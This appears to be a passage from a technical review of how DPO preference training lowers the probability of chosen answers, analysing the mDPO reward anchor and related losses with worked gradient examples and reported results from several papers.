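### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The clearest evidence of harm comes from that experiment, in which Razin and colleagues tried to make the chat models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 450 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour, dropped 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled answers, and used 85% of the rest for training.

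For each prompt, the team sampled two answers from the model they were about to train. A separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the winner. They then ran DPO for one pass through the data, with β = 0.1.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the test prompts. Training for helpfulness can't explain these drops, because the data rewarded only refusals.

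Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to the preference pairs. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and Llama's two sampled answers both declined in slightly different words. After DPO, the model wrote the email. Training that made one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, as with "No" and "Never", and the probability moved to answers that complied.

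They then tried three changes. The first added a supervised term to the loss. The second replaced the sampled pairs with "gold" pairs, in which a human-labelled refusal from one of many models was preferred over a human-labelled non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

| Training | Change in chosen log probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
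|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the supervised term |

In the last row, where the data was filtered, chosen answers still lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often. For Gemma, the chosen answers' log probability fell by a similar amount in the first and last rows, although the first run damaged the model and the last improved it. A developer who watched only that measure could not have told which run did harm. The filtered pairs mostly paired a refusal with a non-refusal, so the lost probability probably went to other refusals.

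The rows are hard to compare directly because their training setups differed. The filtered set held only about 18 pairs, so that model also had much less training. The gold runs used one fifth of the learning rate used in the others. For the sampled pairs, Razin and colleagues picked the largest of five learning rates that still reduced the loss, and a lower rate might have done less damage. The experiment shows that displacement can make training do the opposite of what was intended, but not how often this happens in practice. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement may often be benign there.

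### Better answers from less probable ones

The results for general chat fit that suggestion. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Llama 3-8B scored 5.64 before DPO and 6.51 after it, even though DPO had made the chosen answers in held-out data less probable.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied the relationship across many training runs. They used two instruction-tuned Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and a larger private collection. They compared DPO with two related losses, IPO, which pushes the margin towards a fixed target, and a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the chosen answer is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. They tried six settings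 of each loss's main constant.

To measure quality, they had each model answer 433 varied prompts and compared the answers with those of other chat models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. A reward model scored both answers, and the sigmoid of the difference in scores gave a "win probability". They recorded this throughout training, along with the average log probability per token of held-out chosen and rejected answers.

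Win probability was usually highest in the middle of the range, rather than where chosen answers were most probable and rejected ones least probable. For DPO and IPO, runs with very large gaps between the two answers got worse after about 1,000 steps. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between chosen log probability and win probability better than a straight line, cutting the error by about a quarter for both models. A reduction of that size suggests a real turning point, although a bent curve always fits at least as well as a straight one and points from the same run are not independent. The turning point also matches the pattern that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found with summaries.

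The length of the models' output does not seem to explain the result, since Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between it and the probability of chosen answers.

They also added a supervised term to DPO at four strengths. When the term hardly changed the probability of chosen answers, it hardly changed win probability either. When it raised that probability, raising it too far could hurt performance.

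Shi and colleagues attribute the middle optimum to a trade-off between variety and factual recall. Models with less probable chosen answers used a wider range of word sequences across prompts, which seemed to help on unfamiliar open-ended questions early in training. But models with more probable chosen answers scored higher on two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA. They still scored higher when GPT-4o graded the answers by meaning rather than exact wording.

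The study has two limits as evidence about displacement. It measures quality with a single reward model's score, and that model may share some of the biases of the preference data. It also reports raw average log probabilities without comparing them to the reference model's, so the "middle of the range" does not correspond to any particular implicit reward and could lie above or below the starting point.

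### Two warning signs

If some decline is useful and too much is harmful, a developer needs to know when to stop training. Shi and colleagues propose two signals, both computed from the ten most probable next tokens at each position.

The first is a fall in their entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over them. Suppose the word from the chosen answer starts with probability 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, giving an entropy of about 0.7 bits. If training lowers the chosen word to 0.4 and raises another to 0.4, with the other eight sharing the rest equally, entropy rises to about 2.1 bits. If that other word then reaches 0.91 and the chosen word drops to 0.01, entropy returns to about 0.7 bits. A rise followed by a fall can therefore mean that the model has gone from allowing alternatives to replacing the preferred words.

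In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, and its turning point often coincided with that of win probability. After that, the models' output kept getting more varied. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the models were producing less relevant or nonsensical words.

The second signal is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. It appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. More probability went to less likely tokens, which makes output more random and can cause a model to mix languages.

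Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold. A developer can track both signals during training without generating answers or having a judge score them. However, Shi and colleagues identified the signals and showed their usefulness on the same runs, and they give no threshold that would work for a new model.

### A few tokens that carry much of the fall

An answer's probability can also change unevenly across its tokens, which a total doesn't show. Im, Danieli and colleagues broke the change down by token in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026). They trained three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for one pass through UltraFeedback and computed each token's log ratio, which is its implicit reward without the factor β.

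For Llama trained with DPO, most token log ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5. The distribution of the lowest ratio in each answer peaked near −10, which means the token has about 1/22,000 of its former probability.

In a hypothetical 100-token answer, one such token has a log ratio of −10 and the other 99 average −0.05. The answer's log probability falls by about 15, and two-thirds of that drop comes from the one token. The per-token average of −0.15 looks like a mild decline across the whole answer, although the other 99 tokens have barely changed.

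Im and colleagues conclude that outliers account for most of the displacement, and that this explains how the output can improve while the measured probability falls. If one word in the chosen answer becomes nearly impossible, the model can use another word at that point and continue.

The effect of a falling log ratio on the model's writing depends on how likely the token was to begin with. If a token's probability drops from 0.001 to 0.00000005, its log ratio is about −10, but the model rarely chose it anyway. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.00004, the log ratio is also about −10, but the model will now almost always write something else. The paper's gradient analysis suggests that the first case may be common. The gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so tokens that are already improbable can dominate a training step.

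This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. In any long answer, the lowest of several hundred values will be far from typical, and even a log ratio of −2.5 means that a token has fallen to about 8% of its former probability. If 200 ordinary tokens lose 0.1 each, they contribute as much as two outliers at −10. The distributions alone do not show how much each group contributes to the total, or whether the outliers are filler words or words that carry the meaning.

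The output didn't improve in every respect either. Im and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against GPT-4's. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and one corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Raw win rate, before and after DPO | Length-corrected win rate, before and after DPO | Average change on seven general tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
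| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.5%, 18.1% | 18.2%, 23.7% | −2.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.1%, 24.2% | 18.8%, 21.7% | −3.25 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 2.9%, 8.1% | 4.5%, 9.0% | −1.58 |

All three models' scores fell overall on the general tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning, although Llama improved on two of the seven. When Im and colleagues added a loss term that mainly reduced the outliers, Llama's average on these tests ended 3.04 points above its starting value instead of 3.25 below. The outliers may therefore cause some of the decline, but the modified loss also adjusted for answer length, which could account for part of the gain.

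### Harm without a fall

Jian and colleagues found that DPO can make a wrong answer more probable even when the chosen answers also gain probability. They sampled 500 replies to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it to prefer five correct replies to five incorrect ones, leaving out the reply the model was most likely to give. The correct replies became more probable and the incorrect ones less so, but the omitted reply also became more probable. If that reply is wrong, DPO has reinforced a mistake that was not in any training pair.

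The same paper reports that DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The small Qwen model scored 36.3% originally, 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 35.4% after DPO on top of that, erasing the gain. LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 50.5% to 49.6%. These scores show that DPO can do harm, but they don't show that displacement caused it, because the paper does not tie them to the probability of the chosen answers.

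### What carries over to models that read images

Vision-language models use the same DPO loss, so their chosen answers are likely to lose probability too. The size of the fall is much harder to predict because it depends on the pairs. In the refusal experiment, two models assigned chosen answers less probability after training on pairs of their own samples, and more after training on clearly contrasting pairs from many models. Vision-language datasets vary similarly, from Yu and colleagues' lightly corrected answers to the answers from 12 models in the mDPO data.

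The refusal experiment also suggests a risk specific to images. In that experiment, the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved to answers that complied. A similar problem could arise with images if both answers in a preference pair describe the picture correctly and differ mainly in style. Lowering the probability of one accurate description might also lower the probability of others and make hallucinations more likely. Text experiments can't test this because their prompts contain no picture for an answer to contradict.

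Shi and colleagues' trade-off is no easier to transfer to vision-language models. An accurate image description has to state facts, which might favour keeping chosen answers probable. But those facts come from the image, and Shi and colleagues' factual tests measure only recall of what the model memorised in earlier training.

The effect on grounding depends on which tokens are the outliers. Suppose the chosen answer is "No one is riding the motorcycle in the image". If the log ratio of the final word falls to −10, the model can still write "No one is riding the motorcycle in the picture". If the log ratio of the first word falls that far instead, the model may begin with "A woman". The answer's log probability changes by the same amount in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to look at the words that state what is in the picture, or change the picture and see whether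 the answer changes with it.

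## The reward anchor in mDPO

Wang and colleagues designed mDPO to address two faults they saw in ordinary DPO on vision-language models. The models learned preferences without using the image enough, and chosen answers lost probability, which the researchers regard as intrinsic to any loss that only compares answers. They added an image-contrast term to the loss for the first fault and a reward anchor for the second.

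### Three terms in one loss

Let *m* be the intact image, *m′* a damaged copy (for example, a crop of it), and *r* the implicit reward. The mDPO loss for one preference pair is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m',q,y_w)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

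The image-contrast term has the same form as DPO, but it holds the answer fixed and changes the picture. In the motorcycle example, it rewards the model for making "No one is riding the motorcycle in the image" more probable with the intact photograph than with the damaged one, relative to the reference model in each case. The anchor involves only the chosen answer and the intact image. Wang and colleagues set its constant threshold δ to zero.

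Other teams have reused the anchor with the same threshold. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) applies the whole loss to audio models, with reversed or noisy recordings in place of damaged images. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replace the image-contrast term but keep the anchor. In the mDPO paper, Wang and colleagues call the anchor term "anchored preference optimization", but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) uses that name for a different family of losses.

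States A and B in the earlier table have the same DPO loss, but the anchor adds 0.127 to the loss in state A, where the chosen answer's reward is 2, and 5.007 in state B, where that reward is −5.

### A supervised term that fades

The abstract of the mDPO paper describes the anchor as a term that "forces the reward to be positive for chosen responses". Its gradient shows a weaker effect. With *g_w* again the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability, the chain rule gives

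$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\delta - r_w)\,g_w$$

Gradient descent on this term always moves the parameters in the direction that raises the chosen answer's log probability, as supervised fine-tuning on that answer does. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it weights the gradient by σ(δ − *r_w*), which shrinks as the reward rises.

| Chosen answer's reward | Change in log probability if β = 0.1 | Anchor loss | Anchor weight |
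|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −50 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The anchor pushes the preferred answer's probability upward on both sides of the threshold, δ = 0, with half its maximum weight at the threshold. A hard floor would instead have no effect above the threshold and prevent any fall below it. Raising δ to 2 would increase the weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.88, so a higher threshold also strengthens the supervised term. Deng and colleagues write that anchor losses "restrain" the optimization from lowering chosen likelihoods, and "restrain" is more accurate than "force".

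*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a supervised term on the raw log probability, −α log σ(log π(*y_w*)), to DPO, where α is a constant. The term resembles the anchor but contains no reference model, and its exact weight is α/(1 + π(*y_w*)). A long answer's probability is always close to zero, so the weight stays close to α however much that probability has increased. The anchor's weight depends on how much the probability has changed since the start of training, so it can fade even for an answer that remains very improbable.

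How far the anchor's weight can fall depends on the length of the answer. A probability cannot exceed one, so the implicit reward cannot exceed −β log π_ref(*y_w*). For the hundred-token answer in which each token has probability 0.8, that limit is 2.2 when β = 0.1, and the weight can fall to about 0.10. The limit is much lower for a one-letter answer. Cosgrove and colleagues trained on multiple-choice letters and yes/no replies, with β = 0.2. If the reference model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5, the reward cannot exceed 0.14 and the weight cannot fall below 0.47. On data like theirs, the anchor is close to a supervised term with constant weight.

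### The gradient example with the anchor

In the one-step formula of Yuan and colleagues, the anchor adds to *d_w*, the weight on the chosen answer's gradient, and leaves *d_l* unchanged. Apart from the common factor β, the weights are now

$$d_w = \sigma(r_l - r_w) + \sigma(\delta - r_w), \qquad d_l = \sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

In the earlier example, the gradients had squared lengths of 1 for the chosen answer and 4 for the rejected one, and their inner product was 1.5. β and the step size were both 1. At the start of training, both rewards are zero and both sigmoids equal 0.5, so the anchor doubles *d_w* from 0.5 to 1.

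$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx 1 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.25$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx 1 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 4 = -0.5$$

| Loss | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Growth of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.0 |
| DPO with anchor | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

With the anchor, the chosen answer gains probability, but the margin grows less and the rejected answer keeps more of its probability. This happens because the two answers' gradients overlap, so every push to raise the chosen answer's probability also pushes up the rejected one's.

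If the gradients overlap more strongly, the chosen answer's probability can still fall at first, even with the anchor. At the start of training, the anchor raises the largest inner product at which that probability does not fall from ‖*g_w*‖² to twice that. Suppose the squared gradient length is 1 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 2.5. DPO alone changes the chosen answer's log probability by −0.75, and DPO with the anchor changes it by −0.25, so the chosen reward still goes negative. As it does, the anchor's weight grows and the DPO weight shrinks until the fall stops, though the reward may drop some way first.

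### When the margin is large

The balance between the two terms shifts most toward the anchor once the model separates the answers well. If the gradients in the first example stayed fixed, DPO alone would lower the chosen reward by 0.25 for every unit it added to the margin. At a margin of 4, the chosen reward would be −1 and the rejected reward −5. The DPO weight would then be σ(−4) = 0.018, so DPO would have almost stopped changing the model and would not restore the chosen reward. The anchor's weight would be σ(1) = 0.73, about 40 times larger.

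Adding the anchor at that point would make the update almost purely supervised:

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx 0.749 \times 1 - 0.018 \times 1.5 = 0.72$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx 0.749 \times 1.5 - 0.018 \times 4 = 1.05$$

Both answers become more probable, but the rejected one gains more, so the margin shrinks by 0.33. The rejected answer gains more because the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the chosen answer's squared gradient length, the same condition that made the chosen answer less probable under DPO. The smaller margin increases the DPO weight, which then widens the margin again.

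If the anchor is present from the first step, the model never moves as far from its starting point. With the same fixed gradients and small steps, the chosen reward rises more and more slowly. The rejected reward falls no lower than about −0.6, whereas under DPO alone it would keep falling. With β = 1, a reward of −0.6 leaves the rejected answer a little over half as probable as before training. Real gradients change during training, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Limiting the fall in this way could be a drawback for a developer who mainly wants to suppress a harmful answer.

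### What zero means

An answer with an implicit reward of zero is as probable as it was under the reference model, but not necessarily of average or acceptable quality. The full reward in the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues also includes a β log *Z* term, which cancels in DPO because both answers in a pair share it. The term doesn't cancel in the anchor, which contains only one answer. Because mDPO leaves it out, the anchor in effect pushes the chosen answer's full reward to exceed β log *Z*(*m*, *q*), an unknown threshold that varies with the image and question.

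Comparisons between answers don't show how good either one is in absolute terms, so preference data can't supply the missing threshold. Developers who train a separate reward model have the same problem, and Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work handled it by shifting the rewards to average zero. The anchor instead uses the reference model's probabilities as the baseline. Setting δ = 0 is therefore a convenient convention and provides no evidence about the answer.

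The convention has an odd consequence if the chosen answers resemble the reference model's own, since by the earlier KL argument their average log ratio cannot be positive. The function −log σ is convex and decreasing, so its average is at least its value at the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(r_w)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[r_w]\big) \;\ge\; -\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$$

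The anchor loss reaches this minimum when the trained model is identical to the reference model. With enough such answers to each prompt, the anchor therefore pulls the trained model back to the reference model, and the trained model's rewards cannot all be positive. Real datasets usually have one chosen answer per prompt, so a model can still raise the rewards of those answers by memorising them. If the chosen answers come from a better source, such as human corrections, the anchor pulls the model towards that source instead.

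An earlier loss for text models shows that a designer can also set a definite target. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, a paper from 2024, the version for preference pairs is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(-r_w) + \log \sigma(-r_l)\big]$$

The first part is identical to the anchor with δ = 0. The bracketed part pushes both rewards down. For the chosen answer, the two parts balance at σ(*r_w*) = 2/3, a reward of about 0.69. Above that value, this loss lowers the chosen answer's probability, whereas mDPO has no term that stops the rise.

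### When the chosen answer is poor

The anchor protects the chosen answer whatever its quality, even though "chosen" only means better than the alternative. Suppose the reference model gives three different answers to the question about the motorcycle's rider, and people would assign them the rewards shown here. The last column gives DPO's intended solution for β = 0.1.

| Answer | Role in the pair | Reward | Probability, reference | Probability, intended solution |
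|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No one is riding it" | Not in the pair | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "A man is riding it" | Chosen | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| "A man in a red jacket is riding it" | Rejected | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The chosen answer is a hallucination, and the model can already produce a better answer, so the chosen answer should lose almost half its probability. In the intended solution, its implicit reward is −0.06 and the anchor's weight is 0.52, so the anchor would push the hallucination's probability back up. DPO alone would not reliably reach the intended solution either, because nothing in this pair identifies the correct answer. But the anchor opposes a useful fall in the chosen answer's probability just as it opposes a harmful one.

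Yuan and colleagues argue that whether the probability of the chosen answer should rise depends on where the answer came from. If a person or a stronger model wrote it as a good example, a fall is a failure. If both answers are samples from a model still in training, as in early work on learning from human feedback, they consider the ideal behaviour unclear. Vision-language datasets include both kinds of chosen answer. The corrected answers that Yu and colleagues collected are a sensible target for an anchor. In the data of Sun and colleagues, crowdworkers picked the less hallucinated of two samples, and the one they picked may still contain hallucinations.

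Automatic correction doesn't guarantee a good target. Liu and colleagues built their chosen answers from captions by an open vision-language model. They report that these captions mostly covered the objects and the overall scene, which introduced noise about finer details. After plain DPO on this data, 12.9% of a 7-billion-parameter model's detailed descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 19.9% after mDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy captions. The comparison doesn't show that the anchor in particular is responsible, because mDPO also adds the image-contrast term, and removing the anchor from Liu and colleagues' own loss did not reduce the hallucination rate.

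A chosen answer can also be sound but so unlike what the model would write that the anchor has little effect. If the reference model gives a long answer a log probability of −200, raising it to −180 produces an implicit reward of 2 when β = 0.1. The anchor's weight drops to 0.12, although the model will still almost never write that answer. Yang and colleagues found that the results of DPO on vision-language models depend largely on whether the reference model could plausibly have produced the answers in the pairs. They therefore had their expert model's corrections revised to be closer to the trained model's own way of answering before they ran DPO. The anchor adds some supervised training on the answer but does nothing else to close that gap.

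### Why the anchor cannot detect use of the image

The anchor measures the probability of the chosen answer given the intact image. A model can raise that probability by recognising the empty seat, or by learning to answer "no one" whenever a question mentions a rider. The table compares two such models using invented rewards.

| Quantity | Model that reads the picture | Model that learned from the question |
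|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer's reward, intact image | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen answer's reward, damaged image | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected answer's reward, intact image | −1 | −1 |
| DPO loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Anchor loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Image-contrast loss | 0.313 | 0.693 |

Only the image-contrast term distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that ignores it, because only that term compares two images. Deng and colleagues make the same criticism of standard DPO, which treats the image as a fixed condition and does not specifically penalize a model for ignoring it. The anchor has the same limitation. It could help grounding indirectly by keeping probability from moving to answers that fit the language prior, but it would also keep up the probability of a chosen answer that the model had learned by rote.

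The image-contrast term can lower the probability of a true statement. For example, "No one is riding the motorcycle" remains true of a cropped image that still shows the empty seat. Liu and colleagues also object to the term's derivation. It compares rewards for two different images, so *Z*(*m*, *q*) and *Z*(*m′*, *q*) do not cancel as they do in DPO. If *u* is the margin between the two images, the correct gradient weight is σ(−(*u* + *c*)), where *c* = β log *Z*(*m*, *q*) − β log *Z*(*m′*, *q*), but mDPO uses σ(−*u*). When *u* is 0 and *c* is 1, mDPO gives the example a weight of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.27.

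Deng and colleagues tried to measure the damage in a single-image comparison. Averaged across five benchmarks, models trained with a loss that contrasted images scored 1.97 points lower than those trained with ordinary DPO when the replacement images were synthetic, and 0.56 points lower when they were careful edits of the originals. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the *Z* effect, because the losses also differ in what the model learns to reject, which is a wrong answer under DPO and a mismatched image under the contrast loss. Neither team pursues the objection against the anchor, which is a regularizer and is not presented as following from the preference model.

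The two added terms also interact. The image-contrast term raises the chosen answer's probability with the intact image and lowers the probability of the same words with a similar image, so the gradients of these two log probabilities probably overlap heavily. If their inner product is 1.2 and the squared length of *g_w* is still 1, the image-contrast term initially changes the chosen answer's log probability by 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, on top of the −0.25 from DPO. The anchor adds 0.5, for a net gain of 0.15. If this overlap is common in real data, mDPO needs the anchor partly to offset a side effect of its image-contrast term.

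## Other changes to the loss that protect the chosen answer

The reward anchor adds a term to the loss and leaves DPO's pairwise term unchanged. Other losses add a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its probability under the reference model, specify separately whether each answer's probability should rise or fall, weaken the push against the rejected answer, or change what the model as a whole has to preserve. Researchers have tested most of these losses only on text.

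*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) gives a general argument for looking beyond the margin. It studies losses, including DPO, that depend only on the difference between the two answers' probability ratios (trained model over reference model) after applying an increasing function to each ratio. Suppose the reference model already matches human preferences on some prompts and is far from them on others. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that if minimizing such a loss improves the model on the weak prompts, it makes the model worse on the strong ones. They attribute this to uniform regularization, which treats both kinds of prompt alike. A loss with an anchor falls outside the theorem, but an anchor with the same threshold for every prompt is also uniform, so the theorem doesn't prove that anchors solve the problem.

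### Penalties on the chosen answer

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, in their work on the Smaug language models. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reprint its loss, which in terms of implicit rewards is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

where λ is a positive constant. If the chosen answer's reward is zero or more, the last part vanishes and the loss is ordinary DPO. If it is negative, the expression in the brackets becomes (1 + λ)*r_w* − *r_l*, so the chosen answer counts 1 + λ times as much as before. With λ = 1, the loss in state A of the earlier table is still 0.049, but in state B it rises from 0.049 to 2.127.

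In the one-step formula, the penalty multiplies the weight on the chosen answer's gradient by 1 + λ. In the recurring example, where the squared gradient lengths are 1 and 4 and the inner product is 1.5, any λ above 0.5 makes the chosen answer's probability rise. In the example with stronger overlap, where the squared lengths are 1 and 9 and the inner product is 2.5, λ has to exceed 1.5.

Later papers overstate what this loss does. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, write that it prevents the chosen answer's likelihood from decreasing, and Im and colleagues count it among methods that "unconditionally increase" likelihoods. It does neither. When the chosen answer's probability is above its reference level, the loss is identical to DPO. Below that level, the penalty sits inside the sigmoid, so a rejected answer that has lost enough probability can cancel its effect. With λ =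 1, a chosen reward of −5 and a rejected reward of −20, the gradient weight is only 0.00005, so almost nothing pulls the chosen answer back.

The difference from the reward anchor is clearest when the chosen reward is slightly above zero. An example is a chosen reward of 0.1 and a rejected reward of −3.9, with the same β, step size and gradients as in the recurring example.

| Loss | Weight on chosen gradient | Weight on rejected gradient | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
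|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.018 | −0.009 | −0.045 |
| DPO-Positive, any λ | 0.018 | 0.018 | −0.009 | −0.045 |
| DPO with reward anchor | 0.493 | 0.018 | +0.466 | +0.668 |

DPO-Positive has no effect here, and the chosen answer drifts slowly down. DPO-Positive's penalty starts once the chosen answer's reward drops below zero. At −0.1, with the same margin and λ = 1, the chosen answer gains 0.010 per step. The anchor pulls at nearly half its maximum strength in both cases. Whether a developer wants that continued pull depends on how good the chosen answer is.

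A plain supervised term is simpler still:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Its gradient is −α*g_w*, whatever the chosen answer's probability was before training, so its pull toward that answer doesn't weaken during training. The loss in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* behaves almost the same way on long answers about images.

In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, a supervised term stopped the loss of refusals. Such a term can also erase the preference it is meant to protect. When Im and colleagues added one to DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 4.1%, from 25.1% before any preference training. Its length-normalized reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 37.7% of UltraFeedback's evaluation pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The figure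 was 74.7% after plain DPO and 61.9% after DPO-Positive. Part of the reason may be that the two answers' gradients overlap, so raising the chosen answer's probability can raise the rejected one's even more, as in the last row of the table.

### A direction for each answer

All of these penalties assume that the chosen answer deserves protection. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* drops that assumption and offers two losses, one for chosen answers that are better than what the model writes and one for those that are worse:

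$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, independently of each other. APO-down lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected answer's more. Binary classifier optimization, which trains a model to sort single answers into good and bad, also sets absolute targets.

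The two APO losses rank the familiar states in opposite orders, while DPO can't tell them apart. (Without a logarithm, the APO losses can be negative, and lower is still better.)

| State | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.049 | −0.612 | −0.072 |
| B | −5 | −8 | 0.049 | −0.006 | −0.946 |

APO-zero pushes up the reward of the chosen answer with weight σ(*r_w*)(1 − σ(*r_w*)). This weight peaks at 0.25 when the reward is zero and shrinks in both directions. At a reward of −5, it is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for mDPO's anchor. APO-zero therefore resists an initial drop in the reward, but it can do little once the reward has fallen far.

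The paper tests the rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It builds four sets of pairs from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using GPT-4-turbo wherever answers had to be judged, revised or written by a stronger model. Training ran for 18 passes with β = 0.1, and every checkpoint was scored on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which the model scored 41.45% before training. The table gives the average change over the checkpoints, in percentage points.

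| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Supervised training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers from other models, with about 80% of the chosen ones from a weaker model | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 | −1.63 |
| Both answers sampled from the model itself | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 | −0.91 |
| Chosen answer is a light revision of the model's own | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 | −0.91 |
| Chosen answer written afresh by the stronger model | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 | +0.49 |

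The rule works in two of the four rows. APO-down did best when the chosen answers were mostly worse than the model's, and APO-zero did best on the revisions. With the model's own samples, the paper recommends APO-zero because its best checkpoint scored highest. But choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the result, and APO-down has the higher average. In the last row the chosen answers were better than the model's, yet APO-zero made the model worse and only supervised training helped. The paper attributes this to the many ways a fresh answer differs from the model's own that are unrelated to quality, all of which a contrastive loss exploits.

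No images were involved, but vision-language datasets contain similar mixtures. Yu and colleagues' corrected answers resemble the light revisions, where pushing up the chosen answer's probability helped. But a strong model trained on the mixed mDPO data could already give better answers than many of those its anchor protects.

### Less weight on the rejected answer

Another way to spare the chosen answer is to leave it alone and push less hard on the rejected one. Three methods do this with the same formula,

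$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - w\,r_l)$$

and differ in how they set *w*. At *w* = 1 this is DPO. At *w* = 0 it is exactly mDPO's reward anchor with a threshold of zero, so these methods sit between the two. In the one-step formula, the chosen answer gains probability if the inner product of the gradients is below ‖*g_w*‖²/*w*. In the recurring example, *w* has to be less than two-thirds.

**DPO-Shift** uses the same weight for every pair. Yang, Jiang and colleagues either fix it between 0.5 and 0.95 or change it linearly during training. They prove that a DPO-Shift step leaves the chosen answer's log probability higher than a DPO step from the same point would, by an amount proportional to (1 − *w*) times the inner product. However, the margin is smaller than with DPO whenever the inner product is less than the rejected gradient's squared length, as it was in 81.7% of their test pairs.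 When they tried a weight of 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

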